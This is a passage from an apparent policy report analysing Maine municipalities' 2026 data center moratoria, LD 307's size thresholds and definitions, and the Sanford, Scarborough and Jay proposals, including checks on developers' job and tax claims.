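A hospital is not a data center under LD 307's definition, because it does not primarily contain computers, but its server room might be. The definition included "a facility within a larger structure," and a server room is full of computing equipment and has its own cooling. The outcome depends on whether an official applies the definition to the room or to the whole building.

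The question matters little at a 20 MW threshold, because an ordinary server room uses far less power, but it matters more at 1 MW. A university that wanted to build a 2 MW research computing center in Brunswick would probably have to wait for the pause to end.

Wiscasset's exemption addresses the problem directly, though imperfectly. It refers to a "business," which might not cover a public university or a nonprofit hospital. A court would probably read the word broadly because the exemption's purpose is plain, but "business or institution" would have been safer. The exemption also has no size limit, so an insurance company could argue that a large data center for its own records merely supported its insurance business. The town would then have to argue that a facility of that size was not "incidental."

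Westbrook's 2019 definition, read alone, would cover almost any server room, but another part of the code probably keeps a hospital's server room out of the pause. The city treats a use as accessory if it is subordinate to a permitted use, serves that use, is on the same lot and does not dominate the main use "in area, extent, or purpose." A server room inside a hospital fits that description, but a university's computing building on a separate lot might not.

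Other places have tried to define "primarily" more exactly. In Massachusetts, the City of Greenfield's *Data Center Moratorium* (2026) uses a test based on 25 percent of floor area or on primary purpose. An official can measure the percentage on a floor plan, but it doesn't measure electricity use.

### Lewiston's 24 megawatts and a campus of 19-megawatt stages

The first phase of Lewiston's rejected project, at 24 MW, was above LD 307's 20 MW threshold and far above the 1 MW used in Brunswick's moratorium and Sanford's draft. Putting it inside an old mill would not have exempted it from LD 307, which expressly included facilities within larger structures. Cutting the first phase by just over 4 MW, or about 17 percent, would have taken it below LD 307's threshold.

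The developer could then have returned with another phase. LD 307 had no rule for adding together the loads of separate buildings on a campus. Three buildings of 19 MW each could together draw 57 MW, more than the 50 MW at which New York's pause begins.

An official could have treated the campus as one facility, especially if a single application showed all three buildings. That reading would suit a bill concerned with the electric grid, which has to supply 57 MW however the developer divides the site. But the definition refers to a "freestanding structure," which supports counting each building separately. A developer who filed three applications through three companies would have had a decent argument that no building reached the threshold.

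A definition can close part of this gap by explicitly including campuses. The City of Rochester's *City Council holds public hearing to discuss data centers in Rochester* (2026) gives a proposed New Hampshire definition that covers "a building, structure, facility, or campus, or any portion thereof." If Maine legislators combined similar wording with a megawatt threshold, they would still need to state that the loads of separate buildings are added together, and specify whether this applies when the buildings have different owners or open years apart.

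The local rules cover this campus more clearly. Each 19 MW building is far above Brunswick's 1 MW threshold, and Westbrook and Wiscasset have no threshold. To build 19 MW in Brunswick while keeping each building under 1 MW, a developer would need 20 buildings of 0.95 MW each, and the town could count each one after the first as an expansion.

### How low the threshold should be

A good argument for a low threshold is that a project is hard to divide into pieces small enough to fall below it. A higher threshold with a rule for adding stages together would also solve this problem, and it wouldn't pause small projects. But someone would have to enforce that rule by tracing ownership and predicting later phases, so a town with a small staff may find a low threshold easier to apply.

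Small towns also have less capacity to spare. Westbrook officials said a data center could strain the city's infrastructure and services without clear local rules, Mainebiz reported. Wiscasset's first draft cited the limits of a small town's grid, water and wastewater systems, according to Wiscasset Newspaper. A 5 MW data center would use about 0.35 percent of Maine's generation, but it could draw more than three times the average power used by all of Wiscasset's homes combined.

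Megawatts are an imperfect guide to these local effects. Two data centers with the same electrical capacity can use very different amounts of water, depending on how they cool their machines, and one may be much noisier. This weakens the case for any particular megawatt threshold, but it doesn't support a high one, because a town worried about its wells or fan noise would want to review small projects too.

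The main drawback of a low threshold is that it also covers ordinary computing. Budion reported that some Westbrook councilors hesitated to pause a whole industry. In WBUR's *The data center boom meets resistance in Maine* (2026), an industry group made a similar objection to LD 307, criticizing a "blanket ban" and its effect on other industries. The objection is stronger against the local pauses than against the state bill. Brunswick's rule would block a data center like Portland's 3 MW facility, but LD 307 would have allowed it.

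Towns can reply that existing centers stay open and that the first pause lasts only six months. Wiscasset's exemption also protects most businesses that run their own computers, but not a small company that rents server space to other local firms, since computing is its main business. Most of the burden of a low threshold falls on that company, and the burden grows each time a town extends its moratorium.

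Wiscasset's approach still seems the best of these for a first 180-day pause. It avoids arguments over megawatts, covers projects built in stages, and excludes most server rooms. A size threshold matters more when a pause lasts for years, because a small hosting company can wait six months for new rules much more easily than it can wait through several extensions.

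## Places with a data center proposal: Sanford, Scarborough and Jay

Sanford and Scarborough, in southern Maine, adopted their pauses after developers had proposed data centers there. Jay, a former paper mill town farther north, instead asked Governor Mills to protect its project from a pause. Her veto did so, but the data center's planned operator withdrew seven weeks later, and the mill's owner did not return to state regulators for permits until November.

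### Sanford Woods

Sanford residents learned of the proposed data center from state Sen. Matt Harrington, a York County Republican. At a legislative hearing in early 2026, while lawmakers were considering LD 307, he mentioned a large project with its own power supply somewhere in his district. The superintendent of the Sanford Water District then told the Sun Journal that developers were looking at land along the Mousam River, on the city's eastern side.

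The developers went before the Legislature's energy committee the following week. Randy Gibbs, who leads the project, described the Sanford Woods Industrial and Technical Campus, which would cover more than 1,000 acres and include a data center, a power plant, industrial agriculture and cold storage. Gibbs said his family had owned the land for decades and had tried to develop it before. Harrington had called the project well along in planning, but Gibbs said it was at an early stage. He expected that signing up a data center company would take months, and he hoped to supply that company with power within 18 months after it acquired the property.

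Several city officials complained that nobody had told them. The planning director, Jamie Cole, said he knew only what he had read in the press. Councilor Jonathan Martell said some councilors and staff appeared to have known since mid-January, and called for an investigation. Mayor Becky Brink replied that two councilors had heard on the day Harrington spoke. According to the Sun Journal, City Manager Steven Buck knew enough by the developers' committee session to give legislators estimates of the tax benefits.

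Buck said the campus could raise Sanford's taxable property value by 80 percent and cut the tax burden on existing homes and businesses by 60 percent, saving the owner of an average $400,000 home about $3,000 a year. Those percentages are inconsistent if the city's budget stays the same. Growing the tax base by 80 percent would cut existing owners' taxes by 44 percent, and a 60 percent cut would require the tax base to grow by 150 percent. If $3,000 is 60 percent of the homeowner's current bill, that bill is $5,000, and a 44 percent cut would still save about $2,200 a year. The actual savings would depend on the value of the finished campus, for which Buck gave no dollar figure.

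In an opinion piece, the developer, Gibbs, promised billions of dollars in new tax base, hundreds of permanent jobs and more than a thousand construction jobs over several years. These promises are also uncertain, because he had no data center company to say how many people it would hire.

Gibbs's partner, Walt Bussells, said the campus would start at 300 MW. At that level, it would use about 2,600 gigawatt-hours a year, equal to 21 percent of what Maine generates. Bussells said the campus would make its own electricity with fuel cells, which convert fuel to electricity without burning it. The cells would run on natural gas for at least the first few years and later, he hoped, on hydrogen. The developers argued that because the site could operate entirely off the grid, it would not affect anyone's electric bill.

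Representative Christopher Kessler, a South Portland Democrat, doubted this. He said natural gas is the main driver of electricity supply costs in Maine, so a big new buyer of gas could raise everyone's bills without connecting to the grid. He was right that going off-grid does not rule out higher bills, though the size of any increase would depend on how much gas the pipelines could deliver. Bussells also left open the possibility of connecting to the grid, for instance to sell spare power when demand is high.

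Water looks like less of a problem. Gibbs planned to cool the computers mainly with outside air, and the water superintendent, David Parent, said the district had more than twice the capacity the whole campus would need. Most of the district's costs are fixed, so a large customer could lower everyone else's rate per gallon for as long as that customer stayed in business.

Sanford Woods sought an exemption from the LD 307 bill. Gibbs wrote that he had the outline of a compromise with members of the energy committee that would let a few projects proceed if they met strict criteria, but that somebody withdrew it. The exemption process that the House later rejected was aimed at both Sanford and Jay, according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). In her veto message, Mills asked for an exemption only for Jay.

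### Sanford's 91 days

City leaders had been counting on the state. "I feel like the state let us down," Brink said at a council meeting on May 5, Central Maine reported. Two weeks later the council adopted its emergency pause, partly because of public opposition to Sanford Woods. But the ordinance also emphasized the council's support for economic development, which the drafts in Scarborough, Brunswick and Westbrook did not.

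According to Budion, Buck said a task force would review residents' concerns and recommend rules for data centers, including Sanford Woods. He expected new rules to cover noise, site design and the use of resources such as water.

Press reports disagree about when the pause ended. The most likely date is August 18, 91 days after the vote, because the Portland Press Herald reported that the pause took effect immediately. An end date of August 21 would mean the pause started three days after the vote, but the purpose of an emergency ordinance is to avoid a waiting period.

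The original 91-day pause was over by December. It is unclear what the task force recommended, or whether the council extended the pause, replaced it with rules or let it lapse. If it lapsed without new rules, Sanford would have to judge an application from Gibbs under the same ordinances it had in May.

### Scarborough

Scarborough's project became public a few days after the April 24 veto. A developer had submitted a plan in April for a site just west of the Maine Turnpike, which Town Manager Tom Hall said surprised local officials. Central Maine did not name the developer or give figures for power, cost or jobs in its May report.

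The council chair, Cory Fellows, said the pause was not aimed at any particular project. He said public interest had jumped after the veto, and the town wanted noise and light requirements that would fit data centers into a broader vision for one of Maine's fastest-growing communities. He may have been sincere, but the council probably also had in mind the plan that arrived in April, since it made the pause retroactive to the first of that month.

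After the *Shark Tank* ruling, the developer was in a weak position to object, because Scarborough had already rejected the application as incomplete.

The first 180-day term of Scarborough's moratorium ended on November 30, 2026, if counted from the June 3 vote, or on September 28 if counted from April 1. It is unclear whether the council extended it. Without an extension or new standards, the developer could complete the application and file it again.

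### The mill in Jay

Jay has 4,674 residents, according to Mainebiz, and its economy depended on the Androscoggin Mill for decades. The Maine Governor's Office's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council* reports that an explosion damaged the mill in 2020. The mill's owner closed it in 2023, and JGT2 Redevelopment, a small group of real estate investors, bought the property that year.

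Before the data center was proposed, Godfrey Forest Products planned to replace the mill with a plant where about 125 workers would make oriented strand board, a building panel of compressed wood strands. Mills announced the project at the mill, according to the Maine Governor's Office's *Governor Mills Announces Plans for Construction of Manufacturing Facility*. The project received permits, but on March 23, 2026, Tony McDonald, a partner in JGT2, told the Jay Select Board that it would not happen and apologized for not keeping the board informed, according to the Town of Jay's *Minutes 3 23 2026* (2026).

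At the same meeting, McDonald asked for the board's help with the data center. The Bangor Daily News (2026) reported that JGT2 had an agreement with a national company, Sentinel Data Centers, to occupy a million square feet on two floors of the mill, with work to begin in July. The $550 million co-location center would rent space and power to other companies for their computers.

McDonald told the board that this was not a "big hyperscale center," meaning a huge site serving the largest technology companies. It was not small by Maine standards, though. In *SHUTDOWN 2.0*, a magazine article by Bruns published after the veto, McDonald says the mill can draw 82 MW today, more than four times LD 307's threshold, and could reach 200 or 220 MW with no changes to the grid.

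McDonald made a better case on water. He said the data center would have used around 300,000 gallons a day, while the mill had used 35 million to 45 million. That is less than 1 percent of the mill's use. A town without a big river and an old mill's water system might find 300,000 gallons hard to supply, since it is roughly what Jay's residents use at home, at 60 to 70 gallons per person.

### How much the town's support meant

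The select board voted that night to have Town Manager Shiloh LaFreniere work with JGT2 on a letter asking Mills to exempt the project, the Sun Journal reported. LaFreniere said the data center would not need local approval, according to a summary on Central Maine's *Androscoggin Mill* page. That helps explain why the developer worried so much about LD 307, which would have stopped the state from issuing permits as well.

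Mills relied heavily on such letters, citing support from the town, the Franklin County commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce. In July, *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’* (O'Connor, 2026) described emails showing that the developer had solicited local letters to give her "cover" for a veto.

The select board's letter of support is weak evidence of what residents wanted because the developer helped write it, although developers often ask for such letters and the board voted for this one at a public meeting. The veto message from the Maine Governor's Office (2026) also states that Jay had worked on the data center for two years. That is hard to reconcile with minutes in which the developer apologizes for not keeping the board up to date.

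### Testing the job and tax figures

Mills wrote that the project would create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* gives the developer's estimate as up to 1,000 construction jobs and 150 permanent ones. Representative Melanie Sachs, who sponsored LD 307, said she never saw evidence for the promised jobs and called the project's benefits "overstated at best," according to Maine Morning Star's *Jay data center on hold indefinitely as company backs out* (2026).

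Lewiston's rejected project offers a rough check. The table scales up its expected jobs, first by power and then by investment.

| Basis | Lewiston | Jay, at Lewiston's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 30 jobs for 24 MW | About 100 jobs for 82 MW |
| Investment | 30 jobs for $300 million | 55 jobs for $550 million |

Mills's figure of 100 jobs is therefore believable if the data center used all 82 MW, and optimistic if it used less. The developer's figure of 150 looks high either way. This is only one comparison, though, and a co-location center may need more staff than a single-customer site. Even 100 jobs would have been fewer than the 125 Godfrey promised.

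The tax claim is harder to test because Mills promised "substantial property tax revenue" without giving an amount. LD 713 strengthens the claim, since without the state's equipment exemption Jay could tax the computers as well as the building. The town would keep less if it agreed to return some of the money, as Lewiston would have done under its draft agreement.

### Jay since the veto

On June 11, LaFreniere wrote that Sentinel did not intend to go forward, according to Sun Journal's *Plan for $550M data center in Jay on hold, official says* (2026). New England Public Media's *Developer halts plans for data center at former Jay paper mill* (2026) reported the next day that the plan was "on hold." Groundbreaking had been tentatively set for July.

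McDonald told Bruns that the project was not dead. He said he had two other potential data center offers, and that some large manufacturers were also looking at the site.

JGT2 submitted new permit applications to state regulators on November 9, according to *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill* (Valigra, 2026) and a follow-up story. If LD 307 had become law without an exemption, the state could not have accepted those applications for another year. In that sense, the veto kept the project alive, although the deal Mills had described no longer existed.

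The next day the governor-elect, Hannah Pingree, said Jay should not be a data center "testing ground" (Valigra 2026, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*). She takes office in January, so her administration may well rule on the permits. JGT2 has scheduled an open house for December 10 to answer questions about a data center in part of the mill (The Maine Monitor, *Jay Select Board updated on plans for three large-scale projects*).

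### What a pause does to a live project

| | Sanford | Scarborough | Jay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Randy Gibbs and Walt Bussells | Not named in Central Maine's May account | JGT2, with Sentinel until June |
| Site | Over 1,000 undeveloped acres by the Mousam River | West of the Maine Turnpike | Former Androscoggin Mill |
| Power | 100–300 MW | No figure in that account | 82 MW available now |
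| Cost | No figure from the developers | No figure in that account | $550 million |
| Permanent jobs promised | "Hundreds" | No figure in that account | 100–150 |
| Local decision | 91-day pause, May 19 | 180-day pause, June 3 | Vote for a letter of support, March 23 |
| Early December 2026 | Original pause over; any extension or new rules unclear | First term over; any extension unclear | State permit applications filed November 9 |

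A delay hurts a project more when the project is further along. Sanford's 91-day pause came when Gibbs still had to find a data center company, which he had expected to take months anyway. The pause by itself probably delayed him little, though it may have made companies warier of signing. Scarborough's developer had already drawn up a plan and faced a wait of at least six months, and possibly a redesign to meet new noise and light standards.

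A project can also fail without a pause applying to it. McDonald told Bruns that Sentinel had been seeking commitments from customers for 2028, and that those customers worried the project might be delayed or stopped. If he is right, the debate over LD 307 harmed the project in a way the veto could not reverse.

That is plausible, since companies that need computing by a certain date have little reason to wait for a disputed site. But McDonald had an obvious interest in blaming politics rather than the site or the price. His account also shows that Sentinel was still looking for customers when Mills described the project as "under contract." JGT2 had a contract with Sentinel, but that did not mean anyone had agreed to rent the space.

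A pause can also help a town negotiate. Gibbs has promised that Sanford Woods will stay off the grid and use little water, though Bussells has qualified the promise about the grid. Sanford could use the time to write both promises into its ordinance, so that the developer has to keep them to get a permit. Jay lacked this leverage because its project needed no local approval. It could have passed an ordinance requiring approval, but it supported the project and left the conditions to the state.

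A first moratorium may have little effect on a slow project such as the one proposed in Eastport, on Maine's eastern edge. The city's council unanimously adopted a 180-day moratorium in response to DeepGreen's proposal for an underwater AI data center powered by the tides. The Maine Monitor's *Eastport Council unanimously adopts moratorium on DeepGreen underwater data center proposal* reports that the company had applied to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission for a 48-month preliminary permit to carry out studies. Those studies could last as long as eight consecutive 180-day moratoria. DeepGreen did shrink its proposal, but it did so because the commission had found its application deficient.

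### Why Jay and Sanford judged differently

Jay residents were comparing a data center with the paper mill, which had used over a hundred times as much water. The building, the substation and the rail line were already there. In Sanford, residents were comparing it with undeveloped land beside a river, so even a clean and quiet campus would have brought more industry than they were used to.

Jay also had fewer alternatives. Its mill had closed and the planned wood products plant had fallen through, so if the town turned down the data center, it couldn't be sure what would come next. Scarborough was growing quickly without a data center, so it could be more selective.

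Sanford's council voted for a pause even though, by Buck's estimate, the city stood to gain an enormous amount of money. How residents and councilors found out about the project probably mattered more there than the money. They heard about the 1,000-acre project from a state senator, then watched officials argue over who had known. Jay's developer had not kept the town's board well informed either, but McDonald came to a public meeting and asked for support before the state decided.

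Other mill communities have been less welcoming than Jay. Lewiston's council rejected a data center in an old textile mill. In Millinocket, where the paper mill closed in 2008, a planned $300 million data center had fallen through by April 2025. That spring, legislators were considering a bill to limit how much electricity a data center could use, so that other businesses would have enough. Shane Flynn, who recruits tenants for the Millinocket site, told them that mill towns knew "the bitter taste of industrial concentration," the Bangor Daily News (2025) reported. His worry also applies to Jay, where a data center that took all 82 MW would leave little power for the manufacturers McDonald says are interested in the site.

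The project at the former Loring Air Force Base in Limestone, like Jay's, reuses a place that lost its main employer, but it is much smaller. The Bangor Daily News reported that its developer signed a long-term lease in late 2025 for 115,000 square feet owned by Green 4 Maine and set up in an existing warehouse. Mainebiz's *Aroostook County to get Maine’s first AI data center* reported that the developer plans to use immersion cooling, which submerges the computers in liquid. The developer can start with the 2 MW already in the building and test demand before it needs the other 24 MW from the utility. In Jay, by contrast, JGT2's plan with Sentinel depended on finding customers for a $550 million project while the Legislature was debating whether to allow it.

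## Places that paused before any proposal

Most of the Maine municipalities known to have paused data centers had no application pending. Their pauses were precautionary, meant to give officials time to write rules before a developer arrived. Officials feared they would otherwise have to judge a large project under ordinances written for other kinds of buildings. Bangor adopted its pause in April 2026, before the governor's veto. By the fall, the idea had spread to towns with only a few thousand residents.

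### Bangor's pause and its extension

Councilor Joe Leonard raised the subject at a Bangor committee meeting on March 2, citing the electricity, water and land that data centers had used elsewhere. He also doubted the economic benefits, because he thought the centers offered some construction jobs but few permanent ones. City staff then drafted an ordinance modeled on other communities' rules.

Bangor's council can skip the first of its usual two readings if two-thirds of its members agree. In a March 23 memo, Anne Krieg, the city's business and economic development director, justified skipping it by citing "the emergency nature of this issue," the Bangor Daily News reported. The council adopted the pause on April 13, six weeks after Leonard raised the subject and 11 days before the veto.

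It is hard to tell how urgent the matter was. The ordinance described a city "suddenly experiencing increased development pressure from data centers," but a planning officer told councilors on April 6 that no applications were pending. *Maine Moratoria* found no named project in the city's documents either. Developers may have been making informal inquiries, which would fit Krieg's later comment to Central Maine that the city "didn't want to wait for the state." Bangor's legal basis for the pause was that its existing rules were inadequate, so the pause did not depend on the amount of pressure.

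Chuck Harrison, general manager of the Bangor Water District, wrote to councilors that a pause would help the district understand how much water modern data centers need. The district could answer that question within six months, whether or not a developer proposed a project.

The council voted 9–0 without discussion. Afterward, Councilor Daniel Carson told Turman, a Bangor Daily News reporter, that the city had no policy framework for data centers and no state law to base one on. He said some of his colleagues saw economic value in data centers but wanted to be sure the city would benefit. He also warned that the work might take longer than 180 days.

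In late September, Bangor's council voted unanimously to extend the pause for another six months so that the city could write regulations (Rupertus, 2026, *Bangor extends data center ban*). The original ordinance was to end as soon as new zoning and land use rules took effect, so the extension means the city had not finished them.

The September vote also suggests that the ordinance's August 9 repeal date was a mistake, since a pause that had ended in August could not have been extended in September. A second term starting on October 10 would end on April 8, 2027, almost a year after the first vote.

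### Brunswick, Westbrook and Gorham

The state bill and the veto prompted Westbrook officials to check how the city code covered data centers. The code had the 2019 definition but no site review standards specific to data centers, Assistant City Administrator Jennie Franceschi told Central Maine. Maine House Speaker Ryan Fecteau had called the veto a "disastrous decision" and urged local leaders to adopt pauses. Mayor David Morse's office cited concern from lawmakers, including Fecteau, when it announced the city's proposal.

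Morse said he wanted to avoid "scrambling" when a developer came. He told a council committee on May 18 that the new policy might specify where data centers could go, or that the city might decide they "just don't fit for our community," Budion reported.

Even the committee members who hesitated to pause a whole industry supported sending the proposal to the full council. Their unease was reasonable, because the draft covered data centers of any size and mentioned none of their benefits. A size threshold would have addressed part of the concern.

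Brunswick's council lowered its threshold to 1 MW, which fits poorly with the worry about "these enormous data centers" that Town Manager Julia Henze described to Central Maine. A 1 MW threshold makes more sense if the council wanted to review any new data center. Councilors called the pause "essential," and one of them, Richard Ellis, described the local measures as "kind of a stopgap" until the Legislature could return to the subject.

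Brunswick's council held a public hearing on June 1 and adopted the pause that night. Several residents and a state representative, Poppy Arford, spoke in favor and asked for strong limits, according to the Portland Press Herald. Westbrook's council approved a pause at about the same time.

Gorham followed on June 2. The measure covered large-scale projects for at least 180 days, according to Kaptein (2026) in *Gorham approves data center moratorium*. All three residents who spoke about it supported it. Katherine Atwood, a board member of the Friends of the Presumpscot River, said that communities with data centers had suffered drinking water shortages.

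Other residents at the same meeting wanted a pause on all large industrial development, not just data centers, the Portland Press Herald reported. Amazon had proposed a distribution warehouse in Gorham, and they argued that the same reasons for caution applied to it. One of them, Anne Bilodeau, listed traffic, noise, light and air pollution, and questioned whether the town had rules it could enforce against a business of that size.

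They had a point, since Gorham was pausing data centers before anyone had proposed one, while its planning board was still reviewing a large Amazon warehouse and had asked the company for revised plans. The warehouse was also harder to stop. If the review had reached the substantive stage, a new ordinance would not have applied to the project without a retroactivity clause. A town avoids this difficulty if it acts before anyone applies, which is a good argument for precautionary pauses in general.

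The first pauses in Brunswick, Westbrook and Gorham ended in the last days of November, if they ran from the council votes. It is unclear whether any of the three councils extended its pause or adopted new rules. Gorham Councilor Seven Siegel said in June that the town could add another 180 days. If a pause lapsed without new rules, a developer could now apply under the ordinances that the council considered inadequate in June.

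### Councils that did not follow

South Portland still had no pause at the end of June, although many of its neighbors did, according to Richie (2026), in *Maine towns are passing moratoriums on data centers. Why hasn’t South Portland?*. Hampden, next door to Bangor, considered a pause in July and decided against it. The council spent much of its discussion on how the town would approve or deny a data center without a pause, as Turman (2026) reported in *Hampden councilors decide against data center ban*.

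Hampden's question is the right one for any town to start with. A town whose ordinary review process can already control noise, water use and building size has less to gain from a pause, and it may struggle to make the finding that state law requires for a moratorium, that its existing rules are inadequate.

But Hampden also shows a weakness of local pauses, since a developer who had been looking at Bangor could try a neighboring town instead. Developers may also have looked elsewhere after considering Lewiston, even without a moratorium there. John Blais, the city's acting economic development director, told the Bangor Daily News that the area's power grid and fiber connections attracted developers, but that they were "moving on to other communities" once he explained there would be a "rigid public process."

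### Smaller towns in the summer and fall

By August the idea had spread to much smaller towns, several of them in Oxford County in western Maine, as O'Connor (2026) reported in *Even small Maine towns are weighing data center bans*. Dixfield, a town near Jay with fewer than 2,300 residents, scheduled a vote on a pause because of rumors of a possible data center. Deputy Clerk Tyler Blackburn told the Bangor Daily News that many residents had come in with concerns about how the town would handle a proposal. Dixfield planned to use the pause to study whether it could support a data center at all.

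Fryeburg, on the New Hampshire border, was still weighing whether to ask a special town meeting to vote on a moratorium. Bethel's select board had voted in July to put one on the November ballot. On the coast, Ellsworth's city council was preparing for a possible vote in August. One council member blamed a "lack of transparency in the planning process" for the resistance in towns and cities.

Dover-Foxcroft, in central Maine, took up a six-month pause in September. Bucksport, a former paper mill town on the Penobscot River, approved one by October 8.

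Of these six places, only Bucksport is confirmed to have adopted a pause. Fryeburg and Dover-Foxcroft had discussed one, and Dixfield had scheduled a special town meeting for September. It is unclear how Dixfield voted or whether Ellsworth's council acted. Some of these four may well have adopted pauses, because The Maine Monitor counted at least 21 municipalities with pauses or similar ordinances by October 28, compared with the eight whose pauses up to then are described here.

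### The votes of November 3

Seven towns approved 180-day pauses on November 3: Wells, Brownfield, Eliot, Peru, Freedom, Sabattus and Wiscasset. An eighth, North Berwick, approved a permanent ban. The Maine Monitor called the results lopsided.

In Wiscasset, 66 percent voted for the data center moratorium, the widest margin of the five local questions whose results the Boothbay Register reported from that day. The school budget passed on its third try with 60 percent, and a pause on certain rent increases at mobile home parks got 61 percent.

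Wiscasset had more experience with data centers than most towns, but by then it too was acting out of caution. Wiscasset Newspaper reported that Fred Robinson's inquiry about a data center was over and that he planned no proposal. Selectman Heather Jones said she proposed the pause because voters had repeatedly told her during her campaign that data centers worried them. She wanted the town to learn about the effects and then "decide what we're willing to tolerate and what we won't."

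Not all supporters wanted to keep data centers out for good. In an October letter to the Wiscasset Newspaper, *Vote yes for Wiscasset moratorium*, resident Anne Leslie called them gigantic and noisy and said they created few lasting jobs, but she allowed that some might one day be "appropriate for small Maine towns." She wanted time to prepare guidelines because Wiscasset had no ordinances on data centers.

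Bethel is not on the list of towns that approved a pause, and its result is unclear. Before the election, The Maine Monitor counted at least seven towns with a temporary pause on the ballot, and afterward it counted at least seven that had passed one. If these were the same seven, Bethel's question may never have reached the ballot. But Bethel may also have voted and been left out of the counts, since both were minimums. Neither count shows that voters anywhere in Maine rejected a pause that day.

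### The known pauses by date

The table includes Sanford, Scarborough and Eastport, although they had proposals, to keep the local pauses together. Each end date is based on the assumption that the pause began on the day of the vote.

| Date (2026) | Place | Vote | Length | First term ends | Proposal in town? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 13 | Bangor | 9–0 | 180 days | October 10; extended six months | No application |
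| May 19 | Sanford | Unanimous | 91 days | August 18 | Yes |
| June 1 | Brunswick | Approved | 180 days | November 28 | No |
| About June 1 | Westbrook | Approved | 180 days | About November 28 | No |
| June 2 | Gorham | 7–0 | 180 days | November 29 | No |
| June 3 | Scarborough | Approved | 180 days | November 30 | Yes |
| Mid-August | Eastport | Unanimous | 180 days | Mid-February 2027 | Yes |
| By October 8 | Bucksport | Approved | Up to six months | Early April 2027 | None reported |
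| November 3 | Wells, Brownfield, Eliot, Peru, Freedom, Sabattus | Approved by voters | 180 days | May 2, 2027 | None reported |
| November 3 | Wiscasset | 1,363–712 | 180 days | May 2, 2027 | No; earlier inquiry over |

Eastport's date comes from Razdrih (2026), in *Eastport temporarily bans underwater data centers*, published on August 14.

The table probably lists only a little more than half of the pauses. It has eight places that acted before November 3, while The Maine Monitor found at least 21. Adding the seven November pauses to the Monitor's count gives at least 28, of which the table names 15. The number in force in early December could be lower than 28, because the first terms of several early pauses had ended.

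The Monitor also noted that most of the active or proposed pauses could last until spring, which would protect towns until the state can act.

### Towns that may never get a data center

Critics can fairly ask why a town should adopt a precautionary pause on data centers when nobody is likely to build one there. The Bangor Daily News described several of the Oxford County towns as unlikely ever to see a data center, and Dover-Foxcroft was also unlikely to get one.

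Developers are known to have proposed or explored data centers in eight Maine communities: Wiscasset, Lewiston, Sanford, Scarborough, Jay, Limestone, Millinocket and Eastport. Maine has nearly 500 municipalities, so fewer than 2 percent have had a known project. Even if undisclosed talks brought the total to 24, about 95 percent of municipalities would have had neither a project nor talks with a developer.

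Supporters reply that a town cannot know whether it is among the exceptions. Dana Colihan, an activist with the environmental group Slingshot, which campaigned against the Wiscasset and Lewiston projects, said residents had often "discovered these projects in incredibly indirect ways." Her description fits Wiscasset, Lewiston and Jay. Officials in Jay learned of the project there from a Bangor Daily News story. Emails the newspaper obtained showed that the developers offered to brief the town on the day the story ran.

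So the lack of a public proposal is weak evidence that no developer is interested in a town. But towns may not be equally at risk. Most of the eight communities had something a developer could use, such as an old mill, a former air base or the substation of a closed nuclear plant. A town can check whether it has large power connections or empty industrial land without knowing about any private talks. The secrecy argument should concern a town that has these more than one that has neither.

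Some of the November towns are also close to real projects. Wells borders Sanford, and Sabattus borders Lewiston. A developer who gives up on one site might plausibly turn to a nearby town with similar access to power.

Sanford and Scarborough both adopted pauses after their projects became public, which weakens secrecy as an argument for acting early. Towns where voters pass the ordinances respond more slowly, so a precautionary pause is more useful in Wiscasset or Dixfield than in Gorham, where the council could act quickly.

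A pause prevents a town from processing applications, but officials can still sign nondisclosure agreements and talk to developers privately. Wiscasset's agreement lasted a year, twice as long as its pause. A developer could negotiate in private throughout a 180-day pause and apply the day after it ended. The developer would have to meet any rules the town had written by then, but without such rules the pause would have achieved very little.

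### What a precautionary pause costs

Ed Polewarczyk, a Wiscasset resident, opposed the pause because he thought a data center would greatly reduce property taxes for people struggling to pay them. He said the town would be telling developers "We don't want you," and that they would walk away.

He was probably right about the taxes, at least for a project as large as the one Wiscasset once considered. That $5 billion project would have been worth about $1.25 million per resident in a town of roughly 4,000. Even with a generous tax agreement, the town might have gained a lot. But no such project was proposed when he spoke in August. Selectman Sarah Whitfield said the town had no proposal and expected none.

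Blais's experience in Lewiston supports the idea that developers avoid places where they expect resistance. In Wiscasset, though, a year of public controversy and the select board's earlier vote to stop reviewing proposals had already given developers reason to expect it, so the pause added little.

The objection that a pause will keep developers away also conflicts with the objection that they would never have come. A town with almost no chance of a data center loses almost nothing by discouraging one. The pause mainly takes up the time of staff and volunteers, who have to study a technical subject and write rules the town may never use. That is a burden for a town with a handful of employees, and a reason to borrow another town's rules once good ones exist.

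A town with a real chance of attracting a data center, such as Wiscasset, has more to lose from a pause, but it also needs rules more, because a large project could change its finances and landscape for decades. Six months is a modest delay for such a decision if the town uses the time to write those rules.

### Rules written during the pauses

By early December, none of the places in the table was known to have finished writing data center standards. Bangor had the most time to work on them and needed its extension.

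Eastport got as far as a recommendation, but the push came from residents, who filed two petitions. One sought a permanent ban on data centers. The other would have required voter approval for new industrial or commercial development over 25,000 square feet on land or 10,000 square feet in the ocean. The city's lawyers at Rudman Winchell thought the ban could go to voters with minor formatting changes, but called the other measure "unenforceable and unlawful," The Maine Monitor reported.

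Eastport's planning board held a hearing on the moratorium and the proposed ban. It then unanimously recommended the ban, with changes that would extend it to every district in the city, according to The Maine Monitor. The original text covered only the downtown business zone, leaving most of Eastport open to data centers. The Quoddy Tides, a local newspaper, reported that because the moratorium was already in place, the city could adopt the ban as written and the council could widen it later.

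The council was due to consider the recommendation in September, and the outcome is unclear. Eastport's voters apparently did not decide on the ban on November 3, since The Maine Monitor listed North Berwick as the only town with a full ban on the ballot. If Eastport adopts the ban, its moratorium will have led to a prohibition rather than the kind of standards that Bangor and Westbrook said they wanted.

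Wiscasset was still at an early stage. An early draft of its moratorium assigned the planning board to study data centers and report on what to change. Polewarczyk questioned giving the board that work, and the next draft cut some of the wording about the board's role. Selectman Cassaundra Rose wanted the town to share what it had learned from Robinson's inquiry with the state's Advisory Council.

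Wiscasset's new rules will need their own town meeting vote, so the town has less than the full 180 days to write them. If they take the same 11 weeks to reach voters as the moratorium did, the select board needs a draft by about February 14, 2027, to finish before the pause ends on May 2. The Advisory Council's report is due 16 days before that draft. To use the state's advice without an extension, Wiscasset would have to write most of its ordinance before the report comes out and then revise it.

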